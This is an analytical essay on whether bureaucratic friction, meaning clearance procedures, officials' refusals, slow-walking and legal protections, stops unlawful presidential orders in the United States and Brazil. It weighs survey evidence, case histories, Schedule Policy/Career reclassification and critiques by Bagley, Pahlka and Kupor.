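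Dividing the 200 unissued orders by the total of 700 gives about 29%, but this isn't a failure rate, because the issued orders are a representative sample, according to Rosenblum, while the unissued ones are those Rudalevige managed to find. Drafts are also abandoned for many reasons, so friction didn't necessarily stop all 200. Late in the Carter administration, a White House aide sent over a draft that a senior adviser wanted signed as soon as possible. An OMB lawyer replied that it didn't "look, smell, or read like an Executive order", and later recorded that he had told the aide to dream up something to put in it. Clearance may have spared Carter some embarrassment in that case without protecting anyone from him.

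The clearance procedure is meant to protect the president. Budget officials told one White House after another that it would keep a president from signing something that was illegal, unworkable or offensive to half his cabinet. In January 1969 H.R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, read this advice and wrote back that the procedure should become standard immediately. Three years later Nixon's White House sent Walters a hand-delivered list of people to audit. A president who wants his mistakes caught will use clearance, but he has good reason to avoid it when he wants something that would look bad in a file. Almost none of the instructions in the scandals above were executive orders on which agencies could comment.

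A president can also consult agencies without giving them a real chance to change an order. In February 1981 Ronald Reagan's staff wrote an order requiring agencies to submit their regulations to OMB for cost-benefit review. The Office of Legal Counsel approved it on 12 February in an eighteen-page memo. The departments received the draft at about eight o'clock the next evening, a Friday, with comments due by eleven on Monday morning. They had 63 hours over a holiday weekend, and some cabinet secretaries couldn't find their staff. On Tuesday their lawyers went to the White House expecting to discuss revisions, but Reagan had already signed the order. Friction did not stop it, and it added to the friction agencies faced by giving OMB the power to hold up their rules.

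Rosenblum writes that orders that avoid review can turn out ineffectual, hard to implement or legally weak, and gives the first version of Trump's 2017 travel ban as an example. But the government faces the consequences in court, after the order has taken effect.

### The orders of 2025

Trump's second term tested how much the procedure constrains a president who wants to move fast in public. Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*, counts 26 executive orders on the first day and 143 in the first hundred days, compared with an annual average of 46 over the previous fifty years. In earlier administrations, the staff who developed such directives often objected that an executive order was the wrong document for the purpose. Rudalevige writes that many of the 2025 orders seemed exempt from that kind of resistance, and gives the example of an order about weak water pressure in showers.

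Some of the more serious orders singled out law firms that had acted for the president's opponents or employed people he disliked. They directed agencies to cancel contracts with those firms and even to keep their employees out of federal buildings. This is almost exactly like the grant case, except that the president published the honest rule himself. Because the instruction is already in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, an official gains nothing by asking for it in writing or leaking it.

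Trump also ordered the attorney general several times not to enforce a law against the use of TikTok, though Congress had passed the law by wide margins and the Supreme Court had upheld it. Such an order needs hardly any staff work. Nobody has to make a list, find a legal ground that will survive a lawsuit or sign forty letters. Prosecutors only have to do nothing, so slow or reluctant officials don't hinder the order. Friction can obstruct a government that wants to act, but it doesn't protect against one that abandons a duty, and it may even make the duty easier to abandon.

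Orders to withhold money fall somewhere in between. The administration froze or cancelled millions of dollars that Congress had appropriated. By June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had almost 40 inquiries open into whether the administration was illegally withholding funds. Rudalevige compares this with no GAO decisions in such cases under Obama, eight in Trump's first term and two under Biden. The comparison is a little unfair, since an open inquiry may end without a finding. Still, the funds stayed frozen while the auditors worked. Delay kept money flowing to the grantees in the grant case, but once a payment has been stopped, delay prolongs the freeze.

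Publishing an order does not by itself change policy, and many of these directives contained long passages of rhetoric with no legal force. Scholars have found it hard to study how far agencies carry orders out, because agency action is difficult to observe systematically. Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, look for a final regulation that responds to each order. This test suits orders that tell an agency to make a rule, but it would miss most of what mattered about the TikTok orders, where success meant that the government brought no cases.

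### Refusals that people remember

In *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*, the political scientist Kenneth Mayer explains why counting issued orders misleads. Researchers who study only those orders never see the ones that resistance stopped, or how presidents came to drop them. Rudalevige's 200 drafts partly correct this, but an idea that a president drops because an aide reacts badly will not be in any archive.

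Famous cases have the opposite fault. They overrepresent open refusal, because refusals make good stories and the people who refused are usually happy to tell them. Even then, we depend on luck for the evidence. Nixon taped himself, and McGahn took notes. Priebus promised to get a resignation that he didn't want, and if a special counsel hadn't been able to question the people involved, it would look from outside as if the order had never been given. Quiet compliance leaves even less evidence. Ashcroft's two and a half years of approvals became public knowledge because the programme eventually caused a crisis.

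A made-up example shows how much this can distort friction's apparent success rate. Suppose presidents give 100 unlawful orders. Officials stop 10 by refusing openly and 20 by quiet delay, and they carry out the other 70, so friction stops 30% of them. If historians find out about 8 of the open refusals, 2 of the quiet delays and 7 of the orders that were carried out, they will have 17 cases, and friction will have worked in 10 of them, or 59%.

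The record can also understate how often friction works, because an order that officials carry out may have victims, who sue and talk to journalists. If half of the 70 come to light, the books contain 45 cases and friction worked in only 22% of them, which is less than the true rate. Nobody knows how visible each kind of outcome is, so nobody can tell whether the real record overstates or understates the rate. The cases show that people inside a government can stop a president from getting what he wants, but they can't show how often this happens.

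### Where the refusals differ from the failures

The president could have tried to get around most of the people who refused to cooperate. Nixon could have fired Shultz and Walters, and Trump could have fired McGahn and called the acting attorney general himself. Saying that friction held wherever the president needed someone who refused is close to true by definition, and it doesn't explain why Nixon and Trump didn't take these steps.

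Exposure probably explains much of it. Nixon could hardly dismiss his treasury secretary during an election campaign for refusing to audit the other candidate's donors. McGahn said he wanted to avoid another Saturday Night Massacre, the evening in October 1973 when the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The next official in line dismissed him, so the two refusals did not block the order. They are famous because they damaged Nixon politically, and the memory of that damage was still restraining a White House 44 years later.

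This kind of protection works only against orders that a leader would be embarrassed to give in public. It doesn't work against Reagan's regulatory order, which he was proud of, or against some of Trump's first directives of 2025, which he signed on stage in front of a crowd.

The people who refused also had support, which made them harder to replace. Shultz backed Walters. Comey and Mueller threatened to resign together, and Priebus's excuse for not removing Sessions was that others would resign too. Laird, the exception, seems to have acted largely alone, but he ran the department that would have had to carry out the strike.

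They also knew what the order was for. Walters could read the names, whereas employees of the Special Services Staff saw one file at a time, and Ashcroft signed for activities without knowing exactly what they were. An official who sees only a fragment of an order, or a version that a lawyer has already made respectable, has no obvious reason to object. Knowing what an order is for may matter more than courage, because Ashcroft's department was willing to fight once its senior people understood the programme.

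This evidence comes from a handful of cases in one country, and two of the main figures appear twice. Laird, Shultz, Walters, Comey, McGahn and Priebus were political appointees, and Lewandowski had no government job at all. None of them resembles the programme official who spends nine days on a list. The junior staff in these cases mostly did as they were told: agents interviewed O'Brien a second time, and the Special Services Staff built up its 11,000 names. Career officials may seldom stop an order without support from above, or they may do it often, through a late reply or a missing attachment, and leave no record. Rudalevige's archives show many career staff commenting on drafts and cutting florid language from preambles, but much of the time they were trying to help the president issue a better order.

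## How willing are officials to resist, and how easily is resistance removed?

Quiet refusals leave few records, so researchers ask officials what they would do. In a large Brazilian survey, most respondents said they would object to a harmful policy, and a sizeable minority said they would work against it in secret. Officials who have served under leaders they distrusted describe much less resistance, and a determined leader can reduce it further without new technology.

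### What officials say they would do

*Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of federal civil servants in Brazil under President Michel Temer. Temer had taken over from an impeached president, a recording had recently appeared to catch him engaging in bribery, and his approval rating fell to 3% in some polls. The researchers asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could do serious harm. The table shows the share who said they would react in each way "often" or "always or almost always".

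| Reaction to the harmful policy | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop it | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit rather than implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

About 12% would use all four secret methods at least often, and 7.5% would rarely or never do anything on the list. Objecting to management is the most popular reaction and also the easiest for a leader to withstand, since management can listen and carry on.

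Schuster and his co-authors measured public service motivation, roughly how much a person wants to serve the public, by asking how far people agreed with sixteen statements such as "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society". Each extra point of motivation went with about 0.7 points more willingness to object, 0.5 more to quit and 0.2 more to sabotage, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always or almost always). So the officials most inclined to resist are also more inclined to leave. Officials who thought they would be easy to dismiss, or whose bosses supervised them closely, were less willing to sabotage a policy, but neither condition was significantly associated with willingness to object or quit.

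American evidence on fear of punishment differs from the Brazilian evidence. Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander's *Why Public Employees Rebel* (2020) reports a conjoint experiment, in which federal employees judged imaginary situations whose features varied at random to show which ones changed their answers. According to Schuster and colleagues, the employees were readier to rebel if a policy was likely to do harm or offended their ethical standards, but neither the likelihood nor the type of retaliation made a significant difference. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilians may have more to fear because good private jobs are scarcer in Brazil.

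Officials may also hide their disobedience from researchers. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by running two list experiments on 557 treasury attorneys in Brazil during the administration of a far-right president. In a list experiment, one group sees a few harmless statements and another sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everybody reports only how many apply to them, so nobody admits to anything in particular. For example, if the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.5, the sensitive statement would presumably apply to about 40% of people. In these experiments, willingness to shirk was widespread, and willingness to sabotage less so. Attorneys who held no political appointment and saw their role as autonomous were more willing to resist.

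Political scientists João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters used Brehm and Gates's three categories in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), a set of survey experiments in Brazil. Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by elected leaders. Officials in the experiments were willing to shirk and sabotage when a policy seemed to restrict freedom of the press or of expression. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2025), Guedes-Neto and Peters compared 942 officials in Brazil, Britain and the United States. The Brazilians were the most willing to resist, followed by the British and then the Americans.

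The refusals by Walters and Comey succeeded partly because each had support, and a larger experiment suggests that support matters more generally. As the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes it, Mariana Costa Silveira and five co-authors asked Brazilian officials in 2023 about undemocratic demands in imaginary agencies. Support from colleagues, a professional association or a trustworthy ombuds office (which takes complaints from staff) made officials more willing to resist openly. Colleagues who disagreed made them less willing to resist silently.

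### How far the answers predict conduct

If a quarter of officials really disobeyed harmful policies, and each acted independently and could not be replaced, an order that needed three officials would fail 58% of the time (1 − 0.75^3). The junior staff in the Nixon cases behaved nothing like this. Schuster and his co-authors acknowledge that they measured only what people intended, and it is easier to tell a researcher you would disobey than to refuse a superior when you may depend on your salary.

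Few people answer these surveys, either. Schuster's team heard from 15% of the officials they approached, and fewer than half of those completed all the relevant questions. Hollibaugh's team had a response rate of 3.7%. Costa Silveira's team sent 296,048 invitations and received 2,481 completed surveys, under 1%. Officials with strong feelings about political interference may be more likely to reply, so the percentages these surveys report are weak evidence of how common resistance is. Hollibaugh's and Costa Silveira's experimental comparisons, such as the effect of colleagues' support, are somewhat more reliable because the researchers varied those conditions at random. Schuster's study included no such experiment, so its findings about motivation, supervision and fear of dismissal are correlations and may have other causes.

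A hypothetical question also stipulates that the policy is harmful, while officials at work argue about whether it is. *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examines the Israeli government's attempt in 2023 to curb the Supreme Court and replace career legal advisers with political appointees. Career officials, like other Israelis, were divided over whether the plan threatened democracy. Those who thought it did were more inclined to leave the government, and less inclined to speak up or work hard.

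This is hard to reconcile with the Brazilian survey, in which the most public-spirited officials were also the most willing to object. The findings may differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. The Brazilians imagined one bad policy, while the Israelis were watching a change that many expected to take away their influence. An official who believes her objection might stop a policy has a reason to make it, but if she expects political appointees to ignore her for the next four years, she may prefer to look for another job.

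Interviews with officials who distrusted their governments also suggest that they tend to withdraw rather than resist. The Israeli article summarises two such studies. Story and colleagues found that Brazilian officials who regarded Jair Bolsonaro's appointees as illegitimate outsiders mostly kept quiet, partly to protect themselves and partly because they thought speaking up was useless. Kucinskas and Zylan found that American officials' commitment to political neutrality held them back from opposing the first Trump administration. Neutrality is one of the reasons for having a career civil service, so it is hard to remove this obstacle to resistance without losing something valuable. The Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* describes interviews with dozens of American civil servants during the same administration, over a quarter of whom eventually left the federal government.

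Kucinskas and Silveira (2026), in *Why some civil servants are more willing to resist unethical political pressure*, report that officials in Brazil and the United States faced a growing number of requests for work they considered illegal, undemocratic or harmful. But being willing to resist a government is not the same as being willing to refuse an unlawful order. A poll after Trump's 2024 victory found that 42% of federal managers planned to resist his administration, compared with 29% of voters nationwide, according to *95% of Career Federal Employees Who Email about Politics at Work*, a report by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group sympathetic to Trump. Some of those managers presumably meant that they would resist lawful policies too, so they should not all be counted as a safeguard.

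### The legal right to refuse

US federal law forbids agencies to punish civil servants for refusing "an order that would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". Roth (2019), in *Do you have to obey now, grieve later*, recounts how an employee named Rainey lost his case because the court of appeals held that the protection covered only orders to break a statute. Congress then added rules and regulations in the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which it passed unanimously and Trump signed.

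An employee who is punished for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates violations of personnel law. If it finds a violation, it can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay and legal fees. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) therefore argues that officials should not see complying and resigning as their only choices. It gives the example of Brian Driscoll, who as acting FBI director refused to fire agents for investigating the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

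The protection does not cover even strong disagreement with a policy. The Civitas Institute points out that refusing a supervisor's lawful directive is good cause for dismissal, even if the employee considers it unethical.

The statute's wording also covers some jobs in the grant case more clearly than others. The grants officer who signs a letter containing a false reason may well be breaking the law herself. The programme official who lists forty organisations is less clearly breaking any law, so an order to make the list may not "require the individual" to violate anything. The grants officer's position also weakens once a lawyer has supplied a respectable ground for the cancellations, because she then has to decide whether that ground is a pretext, and she may be wrong. The law therefore gives the most help to people who receive a complete and plainly illegal instruction, but staff work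 tends to break instructions into parts.

Lawyers disagree about how far employees can rely on the right to refuse illegal orders. In Government Executive's *How Trump's Defiance of Impeachment Probe Could Leave Federal Employees Criminally Liable* (2019), Dan Meyer, who used to run the intelligence agencies' whistleblowing programme, said that the safest course is to follow the order and file a grievance later. He thought that case law and the text of the statute suggested employees cannot legally refuse. Brookings, by contrast, says that employees may refuse an order to break the law and that, under their oath of office, they arguably must. The text seems to favour Brookings on whether an agency may punish a justified refusal. Meyer's advice still makes sense for somebody who couldn't wait eighteen months to be vindicated, because the law doesn't stop an agency from dismissing her in the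 meantime. Brookings acknowledges that remedies can take months even in normal times, and that the administration has shown it will fire people who refuse illegal instructions.

Many officials have never heard of the right. In March 2025 Brookings found no description of it on the websites of the major federal unions or of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports the civil service. Advocacy groups feared seeming to give legal advice, and people who had successfully refused an order saw no benefit in advertising the fact. Even some lawyers for federal employees were unaware of the right, because they concentrated on the better-known protection for whistleblowers, who disclose wrongdoing rather than refuse to take part in it. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, published in September 2026, reports that most public servants still don't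 know that the right exists or how to use it. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, calls it "rarely exercised and little understood".

Soldiers get clearer instructions. POGO's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders* explains that, under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, disobedience is a crime only if the command was lawful, and having obeyed an unlawful order is no defence. Most soldiers seem to understand this. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reports a June 2025 poll of 818 active-duty troops in which only 9% said they would "obey any order". Asked to describe an unlawful order, about a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Most of the difficulty is in judging what counts as obvious. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously unlawful, but a letter cancelling a grant because the agency's priorities have changed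 is not.

### Dismissal without a reason

A leader can get around these protections by moving officials into jobs that don't have them. Trump first tried this in October 2020, with an order creating a category of employee called Schedule F. President Biden revoked it, but Congress left the legal opening in place. Good Authority's *Civil servants are the last defense against a lawless president*, written while Biden was in office, warned that another president could reissue the order and so bypass the protections for employees who refuse illegal instructions.

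Trump did so when he returned to office in 2025, and the category is now called Schedule Policy/Career. His administration issued the final rule establishing it in February 2026, and on 3 June he signed an order placing about 8,000 jobs in it. The people in those jobs became at-will employees, whom the government can dismiss without giving a reason and who cannot appeal (WXXI News, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026). Agencies had one week to reclassify them (Wagner, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, 2026).

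The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had originally estimated that about 50,000 jobs might be affected. Adding even 8,000 to the roughly 4,000 existing political appointees triples the number of people the president can dismiss at will. The 8,000 are only about 0.4% of a workforce of roughly two million, but nearly all of them are at the highest grade of the ordinary civil service, and they include programme managers, heads of regional offices and people who oversee spending and grants. In the grant case, the official who spends nine days on the list would probably keep her protection, while the manager who might have backed her would lose his. If Costa Silveira's experiment and the Nixon cases are a guide, that could matter a great deal to her.

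The administration argues that unelected staff should not be able to thwart an elected president. Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office, said that there would be no loyalty tests and that the 8,000 would keep their whistleblower protections. Dismissing them for their political affiliation also remains illegal. But agencies now have to enforce these rules, so an official who thinks her agency fired her for refusing an illegal order would have to persuade that same agency that it did.

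Researchers disagree about what the threat of dismissal will do. The Brazilian survey suggests that it would mainly suppress secret resistance, not open objections, whereas Hollibaugh's experiment found that retaliation had no significant effect on American officials. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, expects it to suppress open objections too, because people will stop bringing a president bad news. He cites two appointees who never had job protection. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his post after the agency's preliminary report contradicted the president's account of air strikes on Iran, and the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics lost hers after a disappointing jobs report. These were real dismissals, which is an advantage over a questionnaire, but two firings can't show how thousands of other officials will respond.

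Opponents had already filed several lawsuits against the February rule when Trump signed the June order. Moynihan expects the Supreme Court to decide the matter. He thinks the administration began with a small number of senior policy jobs because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that it could extend the category to more jobs if it wins. The administration has not ruled that out.

### Fewer reviewers, fewer staff and less talk

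Dismissing the people who check orders can be quicker than changing officials' employment status. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, and in February his defense secretary removed the senior military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Commanders can still ask whether an order is legal, but the lawyers they ask know that their predecessors were removed. The administration also tried to remove the heads of the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, the two bodies that an official punished for refusing an order would turn to. By March 2025 courts had overturned most of those dismissals, but over the rest of the year the Supreme Court issued several emergency orders that let firings stand while litigation continued.

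Many more officials left. Federal News Network's *The campaign against federal workers turns ominous* (2026), a commentary critical of the administration, says that some 350,000 civil servants left within a year, under pressure or with a buy-out. The workforce shrank by less than that because agencies also hired people, but resistance depends more on who left than on how many did.

Suppose, for example, that in an office of twenty, four people would each refuse an unlawful order with probability 0.2, and the other sixteen with probability 0.0125. The average is 0.05, as in the earlier illustrations. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^4 × 0.9875^16, or about 67%. If the four resign and people like the other sixteen replace them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9875^20, or about 22%, even though the office has the same number of people and the same procedures.

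Schuster and his co-authors feared something like this, because in their survey the people who said they would quit were almost four times as willing to sabotage a harmful policy as those who would stay. They describe public-spirited bureaucracies as a temporary defence. Evidence from the United States is somewhat more reassuring. Fenizia and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel survey to study the personnel changes of 2025. Federal employees became less engaged and less satisfied, especially Democrats and independents, but the researchers found no partisan difference in who left. So the departures do not seem to have made the workforce more Republican. The people most likely to refuse an unlawful order could still have left, since party is a poor measure of that, and some of those who stayed may have stopped trying.

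Leaders can also try to stop officials from talking. The UnPopulist's *Trump’s Unprecedented Government-Wide Gag Order Is Designed to Silence Whistleblowers* (June 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the administration, quoted a Washington Post report on a draft non-disclosure agreement for every federal employee. The draft covered "pre-decisional or deliberative material", which would include the list, the legal memo and nearly everything else in the grant case before the letters went out. It described signing as voluntary but added that anyone who didn't sign might lose their job. It had exceptions for whistleblowers, but an official would have to be confident that she qualified for one before calling a reporter.

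### Brazil's protected civil servants

Job protection may not be enough to preserve officials' ability to resist. Brazil's federal civil servants get their jobs through written exams and are very hard to dismiss, so they should have been well placed to resist Bolsonaro, who was president from 2019 to the end of 2022. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta (2023) interviewed more than 100 public officials, with environmental agencies as their main case. They found that resistance worked at first, but Bolsonaro's government learned from its failures, changed its methods and came to dominate many key parts of the bureaucracy.

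A government can route orders around officials who might resist them, without dismissing anyone from the civil service. Costa Silveira points out that a tenured official who holds a management post can lose the post and keep her job. The Israeli article lists other methods that scholars have observed in several countries: leaders promote loyalists, keep career staff out of meetings, and move money to new units whose members they trust. Nixon's tax service used a version of this last method when it set up the Special Services Staff.

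Rules protected Brazilian officials only temporarily. *The Procedural Politicking Tug of War*, which draws on 164 interviews with them, describes how officials defended themselves with existing procedures and how politicians responded by changing or reinterpreting those procedures. Both sides got better at this, but the politicians had a lasting advantage because only they could rewrite the rules.

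Resistance lasted longer where Bolsonaro did not control every institution involved. Dias and Schapiro (2026), in *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state*, argue that environmental policy in Brazil was harder to capture because several bodies had overlapping authority over it. A president who had subdued one agency still had to deal with others, including some run by politicians who did not answer to him. The same overlap would make an ordinary environmental programme slower and more expensive to run under any president.

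## Does friction stop unlawful orders more often than lawful ones?

A useful check mainly stops the orders it should. In the documented cases, officials stopped some unlawful or reckless orders, but to judge friction we also need to know how many lawful orders it stopped and how valuable those orders were.

### Why most blocked orders may be lawful

Suppose a president gives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, and friction blocks 40% of the unlawful orders and 10% of the lawful ones (these figures are also invented). Friction then blocks 8 unlawful orders and 98 lawful ones. An unlawful order is four times as likely to be blocked as a lawful one, but only 8 of the 106 blocked orders, about 8%, are unlawful, because the president gave far more lawful orders.

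If a share p of orders is unlawful, and friction blocks a fraction s of the unlawful orders and a fraction f of the lawful ones, the unlawful share of blocked orders is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is small, this share depends heavily on f. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are unlawful and friction blocks 8 of them. If it also blocks 10% of the lawful orders, or 98, the unlawful share of blocked orders is about 8%. If it blocks only 2% of the lawful orders, or about 20, the share rises to about 29%. Blocking all 20 unlawful orders while still blocking 98 lawful ones would raise the share to only 17%.

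Giving more people the power to stop orders tends to lower the share of stopped orders that are unlawful. Suppose each official who handles an order has an independent 5% chance of stopping it if it is unlawful and a 1% chance if it is lawful.

| People who can stop an order | Unlawful orders stopped (of 20) | Lawful orders stopped (of 980) | Unlawful share of stopped orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 29 | 9% |
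| 20 | 13 | 178 | 7% |
| 100 | 20 | 621 | 3% |

With a hundred such people almost no unlawful order survives, but nearly two thirds of the lawful ones fail too.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, applies a similar test to the courts in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). Many lawyers defend strict judicial review as a remedy for capture, which is when an agency serves a private interest instead of the public. Bagley replies that strict review can work only if the actions judges strike down are more likely to be products of capture than the ones they uphold. Even then, the gain has to outweigh the harm of striking down good actions by mistake. In the first example, friction stops about 12 lawful orders for each unlawful one, so it is worthwhile only if the average unlawful order does at least 12 times as much harm as losing the average lawful order. If friction blocks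 only 2% of lawful orders, the ratio falls to about two and a half.

A twelve-to-one ratio may be acceptable when the unlawful order is an assassination and the lawful one concerns shower heads. But the ratio leaves out the 882 lawful orders that went through late, some of which may have been urgent.

The assumption that friction falls more heavily on unlawful orders could also be wrong. Bagley points out that agencies do not advertise their corruption, and a group with the resources to capture an agency can also pay for elaborate public-spirited justifications. An unusually well-defended action could therefore be a sign of capture. In the grant case, the lawyer who suggests a change in the agency's priorities makes the cancellations look more respectable than many honest decisions. Presidents may also keep unlawful orders away from people who would object, as Nixon did with his audit list.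 But Walters resisted because he could see what the list was for. Nobody has measured how often friction blocks either kind of order, so the fourfold difference in the example is a guess, and probably a favourable one.

### What delay costs

Bagley's wider concern is that legal procedures reduce state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Each procedure takes staff time, and even a small one can leave a project waiting for approval from a manager who oversees many other projects. In the meantime, opponents can lobby Congress and the White House, and an election or a change of appointees may end the project. If the agency finishes, it may have to defend its work in court, where about one challenge in three succeeds on some ground. Bagley says agencies therefore soften or avoid actions likely to provoke lawsuits, including some of the most useful actions.

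One of the bottlenecks is the office that has reviewed agencies' regulations since Reagan's order of 1981. Its staff of about four dozen reviews between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. Lisa Heinzerling, a former Environmental Protection Agency official whom Bagley quotes, reports that many rules stay there long past the 90- or 120-day deadline, some for years. Cass Sunstein, who ran the office under Obama, says that delays that look unwarranted from outside usually reflect a judgment that important questions need more discussion. He may be right about many of the rules, but the discussion still delays them.

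Other parts of government are slow too. Pahlka (2024), an essay by a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, cites a Government Accountability Office report that found making a rule through public notice and comment took four years on average. AEI's *Rituals Over Results* reports that the same office found the Defense Department took a median of 255 days to complete the administrative work on large contracts, nearly 70 days longer than in 2019. Those figures only run to 2022.

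Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote the Niskanen essay, also describes how safeguards can block the wrong people. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer couldn't match the programming tools listed in his application to the wording of the job description, so he was rejected in the first round. When the team asked the personnel office to speak to him, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials had intervened several times, even though the hiring rules go back to anti-patronage laws meant to stop people from getting jobs through connections.

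Pahlka calls this a "cascade of rigidity". Each layer of the hierarchy interprets a sensible law a little more strictly than the layer above, because officials get blamed for a risk that goes wrong but seldom for something that never happened. For example, a law on information security offers about 300 controls so that technical teams can choose the relevant ones. In practice, everyone in the chain must approve a project and one objection is enough to stop it, so teams have to implement all the controls, which can add months or even years. The people who object are protecting themselves, and they have the same reason to do so whether or not the order is lawful.

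Some evidence suggests the problem is smaller than this. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them, fairly quickly. They concluded that procedure had not paralysed rulemaking. Bagley responds that the serious delays affect economically important rules, while the Yackees counted mostly routine ones. He adds that agencies may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones, and that a more complicated economy should have produced more rules anyway. These are reasonable doubts about the count, but they don't show how much regulation the country has lost.

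Friction also helps some of the people an action affects more than others. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. By Bagley's account, industry sent in 81% of the comments on the draft rules and public interest groups 4%, and rules that drew more comments were more likely to become weaker. An organisation with lawyers can use delay well whether or not the government has wronged it. The hospital and the university in the grant case could afford to fight, but a person waiting for a disability payment usually can't.

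Bagley criticizes procedures that the law imposes, which are only the designed part of friction. A government could repeal many of the rules he dislikes and still depend on an official who takes nine days over a list. He accepts that some procedures are worth having, and he notes that job protections for civil servants limit how far a president can control agencies.

### Slow government and leaders who promise to break it

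If friction makes government fail often enough, voters may choose a leader who promises to get rid of it. Friction would then be gone just when it was needed to stop an unlawful order. So even if friction stopped unlawful orders more often than lawful ones for years, it could still leave people less safe.

Pahlka makes a version of this argument. She relies on the political scientist Joe Soss, whose research in the 1990s found that taking part in benefit programmes for people on low incomes significantly reduces the chance that someone will vote. He explained that people judge how government works in general by how a welfare office treats them. Pahlka asks how many of them still stay home on election day, now that they can vote for a candidate who promises to destroy the administrative state.

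She offers no evidence on how they vote, and Soss's finding is about people who don't vote. Still, politicians do use the argument. When Kupor, the head of the personnel office, defended the plan to strip some officials of their protection from dismissal, he said that officials' lack of accountability is a key reason why government so often fails to deliver results.

Bagley similarly argues that people accept an agency as legitimate mainly when they find it capable, prompt and fair, and that strict procedure matters less than lawyers think. One of his examples is the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without public notice and comment. In a 2018 poll, 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and 19% unfavourably. He acknowledges that popularity is not quite the same as legitimacy. His examples also include the armed forces and the police, whose public standing probably has little to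 do with administrative law.

He is less convincing on the danger from the presidency itself. In 2019 he wrote that law built around fear of a "pathological presidency" may do more harm than such a presidency, because "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not". Trump returned to office in 2025. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* argues that the value of state capacity depends on what the state does with it, and cites how quickly Trump's second administration sent troops into cities and built the detention site known as Alligator Alcatraz. Both arguments can be true of the same government, which may detain people too quickly even if it takes too long to hire a programmer.

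### Officials nobody elected

Kupor's main objection to friction would apply even if friction had no practical drawbacks. *I am a Stalwart, and I want my reward* (Kupor, 2026) starts from the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Because political appointees are a tiny fraction of the workforce, a president can do this only through people he did not choose. Voters can remove the president at the next election, but they can't remove a programme official, and Kupor says the president hardly can either. If officials pursue their own policies, an election changes who gives the orders without changing what the government does. WXXI News reports that when Trump reclassified the 8,000 senior jobs in June 2026, Kupor called the order a "restoration" of the democratic process.

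This objection is hardest to answer when officials resist by slow-walking. If an official refuses openly, the president can argue with her, overrule her or give the task to someone else, and voters can find out who was responsible. If she quietly mislays the file, voters will blame the president for her decision. She never has to defend her view of the policy, and nobody gets a chance to tell her that she has misunderstood it.

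Unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, is the legal version of the objection. The president had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the causes the statute required, and the Supreme Court (2026) sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise his power, because only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Ballotpedia).

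The ruling concerned an agency's heads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the court left open whether the president can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint, and on the same day it upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors. The administration has gone further and dismissed hundreds of lower officials on constitutional grounds. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a case brought by two immigration judges, whose lawyer says the government's argument could let the president fire every civil servant at will. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against them in March. In October, though, federal district judge Jesse Furman said that accepting the administration's view would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional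 system", Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge*.

Kupor gives little evidence of obstruction to support his theory. He says there are "many clear examples" of officials resisting or slow-walking a president's policies, but names none. He reports that agencies dismissed only about 3,000 established employees for poor performance or misconduct in the 2023 financial year, which he puts at 0.3% of the workforce. (It would be nearer 0.14% of the 2.1 million career employees he counts.) The low dismissal rate suggests that officials have secure jobs, but not that they use that security to defy presidents.

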